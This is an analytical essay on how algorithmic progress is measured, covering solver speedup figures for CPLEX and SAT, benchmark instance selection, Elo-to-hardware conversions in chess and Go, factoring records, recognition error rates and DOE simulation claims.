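The history of PCAST's mixed-integer figure shows that a time limit can have a large effect even without penalties. In late 2007, Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on almost 1,900 models with a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He compared each version with the next on the models that at least one of the two had solved, calculated the geometric mean of the speedups, and multiplied the 11 means. The product was 29,530, close to PCAST's figure of 30,000.

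Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly. According to Koch and colleagues, he found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models. He used the same limit of 30,000 seconds, and his total of 1,852 models matches Bixby's later account, so both results probably come from the same test runs. Over 16 years, a speedup of 67.9 amounts to 30% a year, and a speedup of 29,530 amounts to 90% a year.

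If every comparison used the same models, multiplying the steps would give the same answer as comparing the first version with the last. The two can differ because the set of models changes from step to step, as in another invented example, with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| B | unsolved | unsolved | 100 s |

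If an unsolved run counts as 10,000 seconds, version 3 is 100 times faster than version 1 on both models, so the direct speedup is 100. The step-by-step calculation leaves model B out of the first comparison because neither version solved it, so the first factor is 100, from model A alone. The second factor is the geometric mean of 1 and 100, which is 10. The product is 1,000, although the speedup on each model is only 100.

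The direct figure is probably too low. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the models and version 11.0 solved 67%, so for most of the newly solvable models, the old version would have needed longer than the time limit allowed. But leaving a model out of a comparison amounts to assuming that it improved as much as the average of the others, which no one can check when both versions fail. Bixby called the result a "projected" improvement. PCAST presented it as a plain speedup, and *MIPLIB 2010* cites a "pure algorithmic speedup of 55,000" and combines it with hardware speedups to conclude that solving mixed-integer programs became about 100 million times faster in 20 years.

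Bixby's 2017 comparison of software and hardware uses the 29,530 figure, and replacing it with 67.9 could reverse the result. The software gain since 1991 would fall from a factor of 1.3 million to about 3,000, less than the hardware gain of roughly 4,300 that his comparison implies.

One 1998 release, CPLEX 6.5, accounts for more than a factor of ten in Bixby's product. According to Bixby, mathematicians had spent some thirty years developing relevant ideas that virtually no commercial solver used, and this release incorporated as many of them as possible. The test thus shows when the ideas reached users, in some cases decades after someone had them.

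### Which instances get into the test

Before his mixed-integer test, Bixby removed 559 "easy" models from a library of 2,791, along with duplicates and a few others. Removing easy models saves time and avoids run times too short to measure accurately. But as Koch and colleagues point out, discarding more instances as too easy also raises the average speedup, because the remaining models have more room for improvement.

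Public benchmarks have similar rules. For an instance to enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, at least one current solver had to solve it within four hours, and at least half of the solvers had to take ten seconds or more. The four-hour rule favors recent solvers because it guarantees that at least one of them solves every instance, with no such guarantee for old solvers. It also excludes instances that current solvers still cannot solve, on which a comparison of solving times would show no progress. Five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB remained unsolved despite substantial efforts when Koch and colleagues wrote, and their averages exclude these.

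The ten-second rule has the opposite effect, since some models are easy today only because algorithms have improved. If most solvers can now solve a model like neos-1171737 in a few seconds, it no longer qualifies, and the next benchmark excludes its enormous speedup. Whether the two rules together raise or lower the measured rate depends on how many models each one removes.

Users also influence the collection because they tend to submit models they had trouble solving, which makes the test set difficult. But they avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers can't handle, so some kinds of models may never get into a library.

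Once a benchmark is public, developers tune their programs to it. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning on the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which probably made the new solvers look better than they would on unfamiliar models. They also introduced a smaller bias by running every solver with its default settings. Companies have had twenty more years to improve the defaults in the new solvers, so the old ones might have gained more from adjustment by hand.

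Settings alone can make a large difference. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically applies improved settings to an existing version of CPLEX. With it, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems and, on average, beat every other solver in the comparison. This is general algorithmic progress if the same settings work as well on models from outside the library, but not if they help only on the library's problems. Checking this requires models that the developers have never seen, which a fixed public benchmark can't provide.

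The choice of instances will probably matter more in future because, in Koch and colleagues' experience, each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller subset of instances than the one before. Graphics processors may also make speedups vary more between instances, since the gain will probably depend on how well a model's structure suits the chip. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, because these chips are best at calculations on dense tables of numbers and the tables in linear programs are almost entirely zeros. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* now lists acceleration by graphics processors among the field's newer techniques. A method written for such a chip can't run on a computer from 2001.

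### Repeated instances in SAT competitions

Since 2002, researchers have held a competition for SAT solvers every year or two and published detailed results. The organisers reuse some instances, so one can compare the best time on an instance in one competition with the best time on it two years later. These instances were not chosen to show how fast solvers were improving.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 industrial or handcrafted instances that competitors had solved in two consecutive competitions. For each one she divided the later time by the earlier time, and then averaged these fractions:

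| Best time in the earlier competition | Instances | Average fraction of the time needed two years later | Reduction per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 second | 20 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 0.58 | 24% |
| All | 189 | 0.65 | 19% |

Solvers thus needed 35% less time after two years. That is a 19% yearly reduction in time, or a 24% yearly improvement in speed, close to the 22% that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programming. As with CPLEX, solvers improved more on harder instances, though the difference was much smaller.

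The average combines two very different rates. The time fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. The organisers used the same computers in 2007 and 2009 but newer ones in 2011, with a slightly lower clock speed and much more memory. Grace doubts that the hardware explains the whole difference, but only the 13% figure is unaffected by the change of computers. Her summary gives a range of 5–15% a year for SAT, which is lower than most of the rates in her tables.

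Grace's averaging method also affects her result. The 189 fractions were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with a few instances taking longer than before. If the spread were exactly even, the average fraction would be one half, a twofold speedup. The geometric mean would be 1/e, or 0.37, a 2.7-fold speedup. The arithmetic mean of the speedups would be infinite, because the speedup grows without limit as the fraction approaches zero. She used the first method, which is the most cautious of the three. She notes that it underestimates progress because it gives extra weight to instances that happened to run unusually quickly in the first year. She also left out instances that no solver finished in one of the two years, so her figure, like Koch and colleagues' 50, doesn't count instances that went from unsolvable to solvable.

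Developers could have tuned their solvers to the repeated instances, since the organisers publish them. Grace checked this using randomly generated instances, which are new in every competition but generated by the same rule. She compared the times for a fairly quick instance of each type (the 25th percentile) and a fairly slow one (the 75th). Times improved by 12% a year for the quick instances and 29% for the slow ones. Grace argues that tuning was probably not a big factor, because progress was greater on random instances than on repeated ones. But this was true only of the slow instances, and random formulas differ from industrial ones in other ways, which weakens the check.

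### Instances chosen afterwards

A very different picture of SAT comes from João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who collected solving times from 1994 to 2001. According to Grace, he chose the instances to illustrate how fast solvers had progressed. Five of his seven are:

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 s | 0.11 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| pret150_25 | over 3,000 s | 0.21 s | 0.09 s | 0.01 s |
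| dubois100 | over 3,000 s | 11.85 s | 0.08 s | 0.01 s |
| 2dlx_bug005 | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | 2.9 s |
| c6288 | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s | over 3,000 s |

On pret150_25 and dubois100, solvers became at least 300,000 times faster in seven years, or more than six times faster each year. On the repeated competition instances, they became 1.24 times faster each year. It is unclear which computers produced Marques-Silva's times, but hardware sped up by far less than a factor of 300,000 in those years.

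Selection explains only part of the gap. Conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that transformed SAT solving, arrived during these seven years, and Grace's data begin long after it. Marques-Silva's later comparison suggests that progress had slowed by then. On bf1355-638, a solver from 1994 took 311 seconds, one from 1996 took 0.02 seconds and one from 2008 took 0.03 seconds, so a case study that began in 1996 instead of 1994 would have shown no progress on this instance. On another instance, the 2008 solver took 45 seconds and one from 2003 took 17.

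Still, choosing instances after testing can produce a large speedup from ordinary data. Suppose again that the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average time halves. In the tenth of the instances that improved most, the fractions lie between 0 and 0.1 and average 0.05. Someone who presents only these instances will report a 20-fold speedup instead of a twofold one, even if every measurement is accurate. Part of that speedup will be luck, which a new test on other instances would not reproduce.

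This is why Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective analyses, and instances singled out early more than those selected after some progress. If the tester fixes the list before the new solvers run, an instance can't be chosen because those solvers did well on it. Some bias can remain even then, because organisers may reuse instances they expect to stay moderately difficult, which would exclude those about to become trivial.

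Even careful experimenters often need to look at some results before choosing their test problems. To compare old solvers on new computers with new solvers on old ones, Fichte and colleagues first tried several collections of instances on Glucose, a modern solver. They rejected a collection from 1992–93 because Glucose solved almost everything in it within a second. They chose one that took Glucose an average of 86 seconds per solved instance, but in which old solvers could still solve many instances. This was sensible, because a test isn't informative if one side solves everything or nothing. But it means that their near-tie between hardware and software applies to instances chosen to be neither trivial for new solvers nor hopeless for old ones.

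### The SAT Museum

By 2023, SAT researchers openly disagreed about whether their solvers were still improving. Some, including Marques-Silva, had argued that performance had seen no major breakthrough for close to two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues set out to show otherwise in *The SAT Museum* (2023). They collected most of the competition winners since 2002, added two solvers from the 1990s, and ran them all on the same computers with a limit of 5,000 seconds. They used the instances from six competitions, held in 2002, 2011 and each year from 2019 to 2022, to reduce the influence of any one set.

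Newer solvers solved more instances in all six collections, with minor exceptions. Their advantage held even on the 2011 collection. Laurent Simon, one of the competition's founders, had suggested that recent methods of selecting instances favour recent solvers and that the advantage might vanish there. Most yearly improvements were small, with a jump every three to five years. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition as organisers or participants, but the data and programs are public, so critics can repeat the test.

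They also acknowledge that developers train their solvers on the instances of earlier competitions. The 2022 winner, a modified version of the 2021 winner, did better than its predecessor on the 2021 instances, which its developers could study. On the 2022 instances, which neither solver's developers had seen, the 2021 winner ranks first in Biere and colleagues' plot. One reversal between two very similar programs is weak evidence that part of the newer solver's lead on the 2021 instances came from training.

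The rankings of the old solvers differ much more between the collections. The winner of the first competition, in 1992, comes last on the 2002 instances, but on the 2021 instances it ranks above both Chaff, the influential solver from 2001, and the 2002 winner. Someone who used the 2021 collection to measure progress between 1992 and 2002 would conclude that SAT solvers had got worse. The likely reason is that solvers of that era fail on most modern instances, so their ranking depends on the few they can solve.

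Progress in the competition also carries over unevenly to other uses of SAT solvers. One use is MaxSAT, which aims to satisfy as many conditions as possible when no solution satisfies them all. A MaxSAT program may call a SAT solver many times. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside such programs. The winners improved on MiniSat, a solver whose development began around 2003, on only two families of instances. But the more recent solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another use, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution.

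## Choosing the yardstick: chess, Go, factoring and recognition accuracy

A linear program or a SAT formula has a definite answer, so a tester can time two programs and divide one time by the other. Chess programs instead use whatever thinking time the rules allow and play better or worse moves, and speech recognisers get a larger or smaller share of the words right, so progress in both is measured as a change in a score. Converting that change into a speedup factor requires estimating how much faster the old program's computer would have to be to match the new score, and the estimate often differs from one part of the scale to another.

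### Elo ratings

Chess uses the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points in a match, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings come from games among a group of players and are comparable only within that group. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out, a program rated 1800 against humans is not necessarily as strong as one rated 1800 against other programs.

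### How much of the progress in chess came from hardware

Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and judged that hardware was responsible for roughly half of this. According to Hernandez and Brown, she estimated how many points a doubling of hardware adds and credited software with any improvement that Moore's law did not explain.

The trouble is that estimates of what a doubling is worth vary widely. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other. Each extra level of search, meaning one more move ahead, added about 200 points. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that an extra level takes a sixfold increase in speed, which makes a doubling worth about 77 points. But Thompson's figure held only for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and the gains shrank above that. Grace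 also quotes a figure of 60 points from chess forums, and derives one of 0 to 30 points from a 2008 change of computers. If speed doubles every two years, these imply very different shares for hardware:

| Basis of the estimate | Points per doubling of speed | Hardware's share of 50 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belle experiments | 77 | 77% |
| Chess forums | 60 | 60% |
| 2008 change of computers | 0–30 | 0–30% |

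"Half" is a reasonable middle value for this range, but the data would also fit a third or three quarters.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives hardware much more of the credit. It compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. But algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, so a comparison that includes only computing power credits hardware with some of the gains from software. The same problem affects Levy and Newborn's evidence that the best programs gained 200 points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989. As Grace observes, hardware can account for all of that gain only if software made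 almost no progress in those years.

### The jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another. From 1985 to 2007, the top rating on its list rose fairly smoothly by about 50 points a year. In 2008 it jumped by about 300 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the jump as equal to four years of normal progress.

SSDF began using a computer with twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system. At about the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top. From the top rating alone, one could credit the whole jump to either change.

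Grace checked two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. Ratings on both jumped too, so at least part of the improvement came from software, though the lists' figures for the size of that part differ. In *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (2009), Rybka 3 is rated 162 points above an earlier Rybka on a single processor, while Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, reported a lead of around 80 points over the previous version in longer games.

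SSDF also ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old computer, which separates the two changes more directly. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives the ratings:

| Program | Old computer | New computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2925 | not listed |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 |

The new program added 141 points on the old computer, and the new computer then added 161. It isn't clear which change mattered more, because the figure of 3066 rests on only 190 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The missing rating, for the old program on the new computer, would also show whether the new computer helped the old program as much as it helped the new program. Another program, Deep Shredder 11, gained 130 points from the change of computer.

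Comparing rating lists can mislead, because their organisers sometimes adjust the ratings. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on CEGT's list fell by about 200 points, although the programs had not changed. Graham Banks of CCRL thought that changes in the rating method also caused some late jumps in that list.

### Modern chess engines on old computers

A more thorough way to separate software from hardware is to run a modern program, or engine, at the speed of an old computer. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, could examine. He concluded that on a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994, it would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer.

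A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke moved the date when Stockfish on a PC could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. He had first estimated old processors' speeds from a general measure, but now used reports of how fast Stockfish ran on them. Actual PC programs did not reach Kasparov's level until around 2006, so on this estimate better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress. In 2022, Thompson and colleagues still gave the 1994 date.

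Neither date is precise. Hippke expects errors of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000. By his figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, the average time per move in his reference games. His table rates Stockfish 8 at nearly 2980 when it examines that many positions, so 1997 may be too late. The comparison also uses Stockfish's rating against other engines but Kasparov's rating against humans.

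Hippke's more useful result is how much strength the engine lost each time he halved the number of positions. Individual steps are noisy, ranging from 14 to 335 points, so the table combines them in groups of four:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million → 1.1 million | 3302 → 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million → 68,000 | 3205 → 2802 | 101 |
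| 68,000 → 4,300 | 2802 → 1903 | 225 |

This makes it hard to turn Elo points into a speedup factor. Suppose that better software adds 50 points, the usual gain for a year. To provide the same gain, hardware would have to be 17% faster at the bottom of the table, 41% faster in the middle, and more than four times as fast at the top. So if an engine moves up the table by 50 points every year, its progress is constant in Elo but accelerates when measured in equivalent hardware.

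*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) avoids this complication by using one conversion for all levels of play. It takes an Elo gain of ΔE to be equivalent to a speedup of

exp(ΔE / 143)

which makes each doubling worth 99 points. That is close to the middle row of the table but about four times the top row.

Another experiment offers a check on the formula. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. The Stockfish team's tests, which play versions of the engine against each other, put the gap between these versions at 631 points. The formula converts this to an 82-fold speedup. The CCRL list, which includes many engines, has a gap of only 379 points, or a 14-fold speedup. The measured 32-fold factor lies between these two estimates, though Hippke used games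 of 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different factor.

The choice of rating list also affects the split between software and hardware. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Giving Stockfish 3 that much more speed added 189 Elo points, which is 50% of the gap on the CCRL list and 30% of the gap in the team's tests. Measured in computation instead of Elo, the new software was worth five doublings and the new hardware three, or 54% a year for software and 30% for hardware.

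Direct matches can't measure the difference in strength between two programs when it is too large. Hippke played Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on the same modern computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A player who never scores could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000. Similarly, when a solver reaches its time limit, we don't know how much longer it would have needed.

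In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver of ChessBase (2014) reports that two strong players had argued that chess engines had improved over the previous decade only because computers had become faster. He ran the new engine Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop about 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and ChessBase sells Komodo, but the result is hard to reconcile with the players' claim.

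Chess engines, like linear programming solvers, are adapted to the computers of their day. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that a new engine may therefore need only a little less computation than the old one to play at the old level, while the old engine would need an enormous amount to play at the new level. Anyone estimating software progress has to specify which of these they are measuring. Hippke later commented that software's share of progress grows with the length of the period, because each doubling of hardware adds fewer rating points than the last, so no fixed percentage is right for chess.

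Other evidence also points to diminishing returns from faster hardware. *The New Chess World Champion* notes that the estimated value of a doubling in speed fell from 50 points to about 30 in ten years. SSDF's next move to much faster computers also brought a smaller gain than the 161 points that the 2008 upgrade had added to Deep Rybka 3. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), the engine Booot 6.5 is 73 points stronger on the newer machine than on its predecessor.

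Hippke suspected that software had little room left to improve on very slow machines, but a more recent test makes this doubtful. *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) estimates that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second, while an earlier Stockfish reportedly examined about 1,000 a second on a 386 PC. The two speeds are not directly comparable, because newer versions evaluate positions with a small neural network, which requires more computation per position. An old PC might also be unable to run the network.

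### Linear, logarithmic or exponential

Even with perfect data, whether chess progress is speeding up depends on what one counts. Take a program that never changes, on hardware that doubles in speed every two years. Using the figures above of one extra level for a sixfold speedup and 60 Elo points per doubling, and ignoring diminishing returns, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Positions examined (relative) | Extra levels searched | Elo gain | Expected score against the year-0 program |
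| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 32 | 1.9 | 300 | 85% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 600 | 97% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 5.8 | 900 | 99.4% |

The number of positions grows exponentially over the years, while the levels and the Elo rating rise linearly. The expected score gains 35 percentage points in the first decade and about 2 in the third. Elo rises logarithmically with the number of positions, so each additional point requires more computation than the one before.

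*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains the straight line. Computers become exponentially faster, but the number of possible positions also grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead, so the search gets deeper at a steady rate. A steady gain in Elo is therefore compatible with exponential growth in computing power, and is weak evidence of whether new software ideas are coming faster or slower.

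Grace concludes that anyone who claims progress is accelerating has to name a measure and explain why it matters. A chess player looking for a good opponent may care about Elo, while a company paying for computation cares about the speedup factor. To judge whether AI could speed up its own development, she suggests measuring research output in the same unit as research inputs.

### Go

In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and one amateur rank corresponds to about one stone. Grace found that programs improved by roughly one stone a year for three decades. Zen19, a leading program, rose by close to one rank a year on a public server between 2009 and 2013.

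Progress was less regular in the Ing Challenge, where programs played strong young players for prizes until 2000. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. The prizes were set at two-stone intervals, so the rules caused some of this unevenness.

Experiments with three Go programs found that doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Near the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computation about 65% of the time. From this, Grace again attributes around half of all progress to hardware, which requires converting stones to Elo points. A rank is worth 100 points on the European Go Federation's scale, so a doubling every two years would add about half a rank a year, which matches her estimate. But that scale is based on games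 between humans, while the hardware experiments used games between programs. The programs on the public server also ran on whatever hardware their owners chose.

Neural networks later changed what the comparison measures. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of all time. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that KataGo, a later neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters, so if we count only the computation during a game, no known amount of hardware would let them match KataGo. But training the network beforehand took a great deal of computation. The commenter argues that new hardware made this training possible, while the search methods were comparatively old.

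### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The answer is exact and easy to check, but the usual yardstick is the size of the largest number anyone has factored, with no limit on computing time. Grace reports that the record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. After 1990, the computing time used to set records, adjusted for processor speed, also increased about ten-thousand-fold. Researchers could have factored larger numbers without any new ideas by using more computers for longer, so the record length alone doesn't measure how much algorithms improved.

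One can make a rough estimate by asking how much harder the larger numbers are. The number field sieve, the method behind the later records, needs approximately this many steps to factor a number N:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

At 5.5 digits a year, the record grows from 112 to 222 digits in 20 years. By the formula, factoring the larger number takes about 900,000 times as many steps. But the work researchers did rose only 10,000-fold, which suggests that better methods cut the work for a 112-digit number by a factor of about 90, equivalent to a 25% increase in speed each year.

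This figure is uncertain because the formula leaves out smaller terms and Grace had to convert between two units of computing time at an approximate rate. If the factor of 90 is too high or too low by a factor of three, the yearly rate could be anywhere from 19% to 32%. That range is still more informative than 5.5 digits a year, which would be the same if researchers had used 90 times as much computation with no improvement in algorithms.

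### Percentage accuracy in machine learning

In 2013, Grace described several kinds of machine learning as making "steeply diminishing progress in terms of percentage accuracy". Computer scientist Ernest Davis told her colleague that in language tasks, a trivial method commonly does fairly well, moderate effort brings a clear improvement, and even very large efforts after that achieve little. Speech researcher Roger Moore wrote in 2012 that error rates in transcribing conversation seemed to be approaching a floor of 20–50%.

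Part of this slowdown comes from measuring progress by accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink. If a program starts with a 40% error rate and each new version halves it, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5. Each version still halves the work for a user who corrects the errors by hand.

Progress on some tasks was slow by either measure. For parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), Grace lists an accuracy of 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The tests were not directly comparable, but taken at face value, the figures mean that errors fell by about a third in 16 years, or only 2.4% a year.

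Speech recognition error rates soon fell below the floor Moore expected. In 2016, a Microsoft team reported error rates of about 6% on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and about 11% on CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives. Professional transcribers made about as many errors. The mistake was in the extrapolation rather than the yardstick, because plotting the errors differently would not have removed a floor of 20%. Moore had estimated how far the methods of the time seemed likely to go, and neural networks trained on more data with more computation replaced those methods.

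An earlier extrapolation erred in the opposite direction. Studies of speech recognition on broadcast news had found that the error rate fell by a constant number of percentage points each time the training data was multiplied by the same factor. Extending that line, Moore calculated in 2003 that errors would reach zero with between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser on 680,000 hours in 2022, and it still made mistakes. This is not a direct test, because Whisper covers many languages and kinds of recording, but a rising straight line in percentage accuracy will eventually pass 100%, whatever the task.

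In image recognition, the change had already begun when Grace wrote. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun on the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% while everyone else was at about 25%. The winning error rate then fell to 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017. It fell by 3.8 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2015, but by only 0.65 points a year between 2015 and 2017. The share of remaining errors eliminated each year fell from 38% to 20%. Progress slowed by a factor of about six on the first measure and about two on the second. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) added a note to its summary of Grace's findings that machine learning had recently progressed faster.

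Error rates also reflect improvements in algorithms, hardware and data together. LeCun said that Hinton's team had used a well-established kind of neural network with "a few tricks", and attributed the team's success to a very efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week on a single machine. The drop in error from 25% to 15% doesn't show how much of the improvement would have been possible on older hardware. Hernandez and Brown addressed that question by measuring the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

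## Which algorithms get studied: scientific simulation and the six-domain report

A case study can use fair instances and a sensible measure, and so be accurate, but still cover an atypical problem. If someone chose the problem because its methods had improved a great deal, its rate of progress is a poor guide to the rate for computing as a whole. Some of the most striking figures come from scientific simulation, where researchers compiled them to argue for funding.

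### A report written to win funding

In June 2003 the US Department of Energy held a workshop for computational scientists and asked what they would do with 100 or 1,000 times their current computing power. More than 300 people received the question, according to *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* by David Keyes, an applied mathematician then at Columbia University. About fifty authors turned the answers into a two-volume report, which Keyes co-edited. The first volume, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), describes an existing programme of 51 projects that cost about $57 million a year and argues that the field could use up to ten times as much annual investment.

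The contributors wanted funding for mathematicians as well as computers, so they had a reason to show that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. They compared the two in simulations of electric fields, magnetic materials and fusion reactors.

### Four ways to solve Poisson's equation

Poisson's equation describes, among other things, the electric potential around a set of charges. To solve it on a computer, one covers a cube of space with a grid of n points along each edge and computes the potential at all n³ points. The potential at each point depends on the potential at its neighbours, which gives n³ equations with n³ unknowns.

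Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, lists the number of operations that four methods need. The last two columns work this out for n = 64, with logarithms to base 2 and without constant factors:

| Year | Method | Operations | For n = 64 | Speedup over previous method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947 | Elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | – |
| 1950 | Relaxation | n⁴ log n | 100 million | 44,000 |
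| 1971 | Conjugate gradient | n^3.5 log n | 13 million | 8 |
| 1984 | Multigrid | n³ | 260,000 | 48 |

Elimination, the method taught at school, uses one equation to remove an unknown from the other equations. Numbering the points layer by layer puts neighbours at most n² places apart in the list. Removing one unknown then takes about n² × n² = n⁴ operations, and removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷.

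Relaxation starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts each point to fit its neighbours. With the best step size, it needs about n log n sweeps over the n³ points. The conjugate gradient method makes corrections that don't undo earlier ones, which cuts the number of sweeps further.

Sweeps quickly remove errors that vary from point to point, but they are slow to remove errors that extend across the whole cube. Multigrid therefore moves the problem to coarser and coarser grids, where a widespread error covers only a few points. Each coarser grid has an eighth as many points, so the total work is proportional to

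n³ × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = (8/7) × n³

Switching from elimination to multigrid gives a speedup of n⁷/n³ = n⁴, which for n = 64 is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. This cuts a six-month calculation to one second. Keyes counts 24 doublings of hardware speed over the same period of about 36 years, so hardware gained the same factor of 2²⁴.

The tie depends on the size of the grid. With 32 points along each edge the algorithmic speedup is about 1 million, and with 256 points it is 4.3 billion, while the hardware speedup stays the same. According to the first volume of the report, algorithms matter more than hardware for larger problems. The tie also depends on hardware speed doubling every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the hardware speedup over 36 years is only 260,000, and the algorithmic speedup in the tied case is 64 times as large.

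The starting year makes an even bigger difference. Relaxation gave a 44,000-fold speedup within three years. The next 34 years added another factor of 384, or 19% a year, which is less than half the yearly rate of hardware that doubles every two years. If the chart had started in 1950 instead of 1947, it would have shown hardware ahead by a factor of more than 300.

The figure for elimination, like the 82 years in the linear programming example, is calculated rather than measured. Elimination has to store about n⁵ numbers, which for n = 64 takes 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and no computer in 1947 had close to that much memory. The counts also leave out constant factors. If multigrid needs 50 operations per point and elimination needs exactly n⁷ in total, the speedup falls from 16.8 million to about 340,000.

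Multigrid is also best suited to problems like Poisson's equation on a regular grid. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004) describes multigrid and similar methods as "more fragile" than general-purpose ones, because they work well, or at all, only on problems with a certain structure. Twenty years after the last entry in the table, the department's simulation programs still commonly used conjugate gradients or a related method.

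Keyes's examples from working fusion programs show much smaller gains. Switching to a form of multigrid made M3D about five times faster. In NIMROD, researchers went in the opposite direction, replacing a conjugate gradient solver with a modern version of elimination, and full three-dimensional runs also became about five times faster. A single upgrade should bring a smaller gain than four decades of work. But NIMROD's equations are also much less regular than Poisson's, and for them the order of the methods in the table did not predict which would be faster.

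### Seven orders of magnitude for magnets

Physicists often model a magnetic material as a grid of "spins", each pointing up or down and tending to line up with its neighbours. A simulation changes spins at random, according to rules that depend on the temperature, and measures the average behaviour. According to the second volume, hardware made such simulations 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995, while theory and algorithms contributed a further factor of 10 million. That is 32% a year for hardware and 91% a year for theory and algorithms. According to the volume, David Landau, a physicist who himself develops such simulation methods, observed that algorithms usually contribute more than hardware.

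The hardware figure of 1,000 is surprisingly low. Doubling every two years for 25 years gives a factor of about 5,800, and the same chapter's forecast for Moore's law, on the preceding page, is a factor of 1,000 in only 15 years. The 1,000 may refer to the computers that physicists actually used for these simulations, which another chart in the volume shows. If the 10 million was calculated by dividing the total gain by the hardware gain, a hardware factor six times as large would make the algorithmic factor one-sixth as large.

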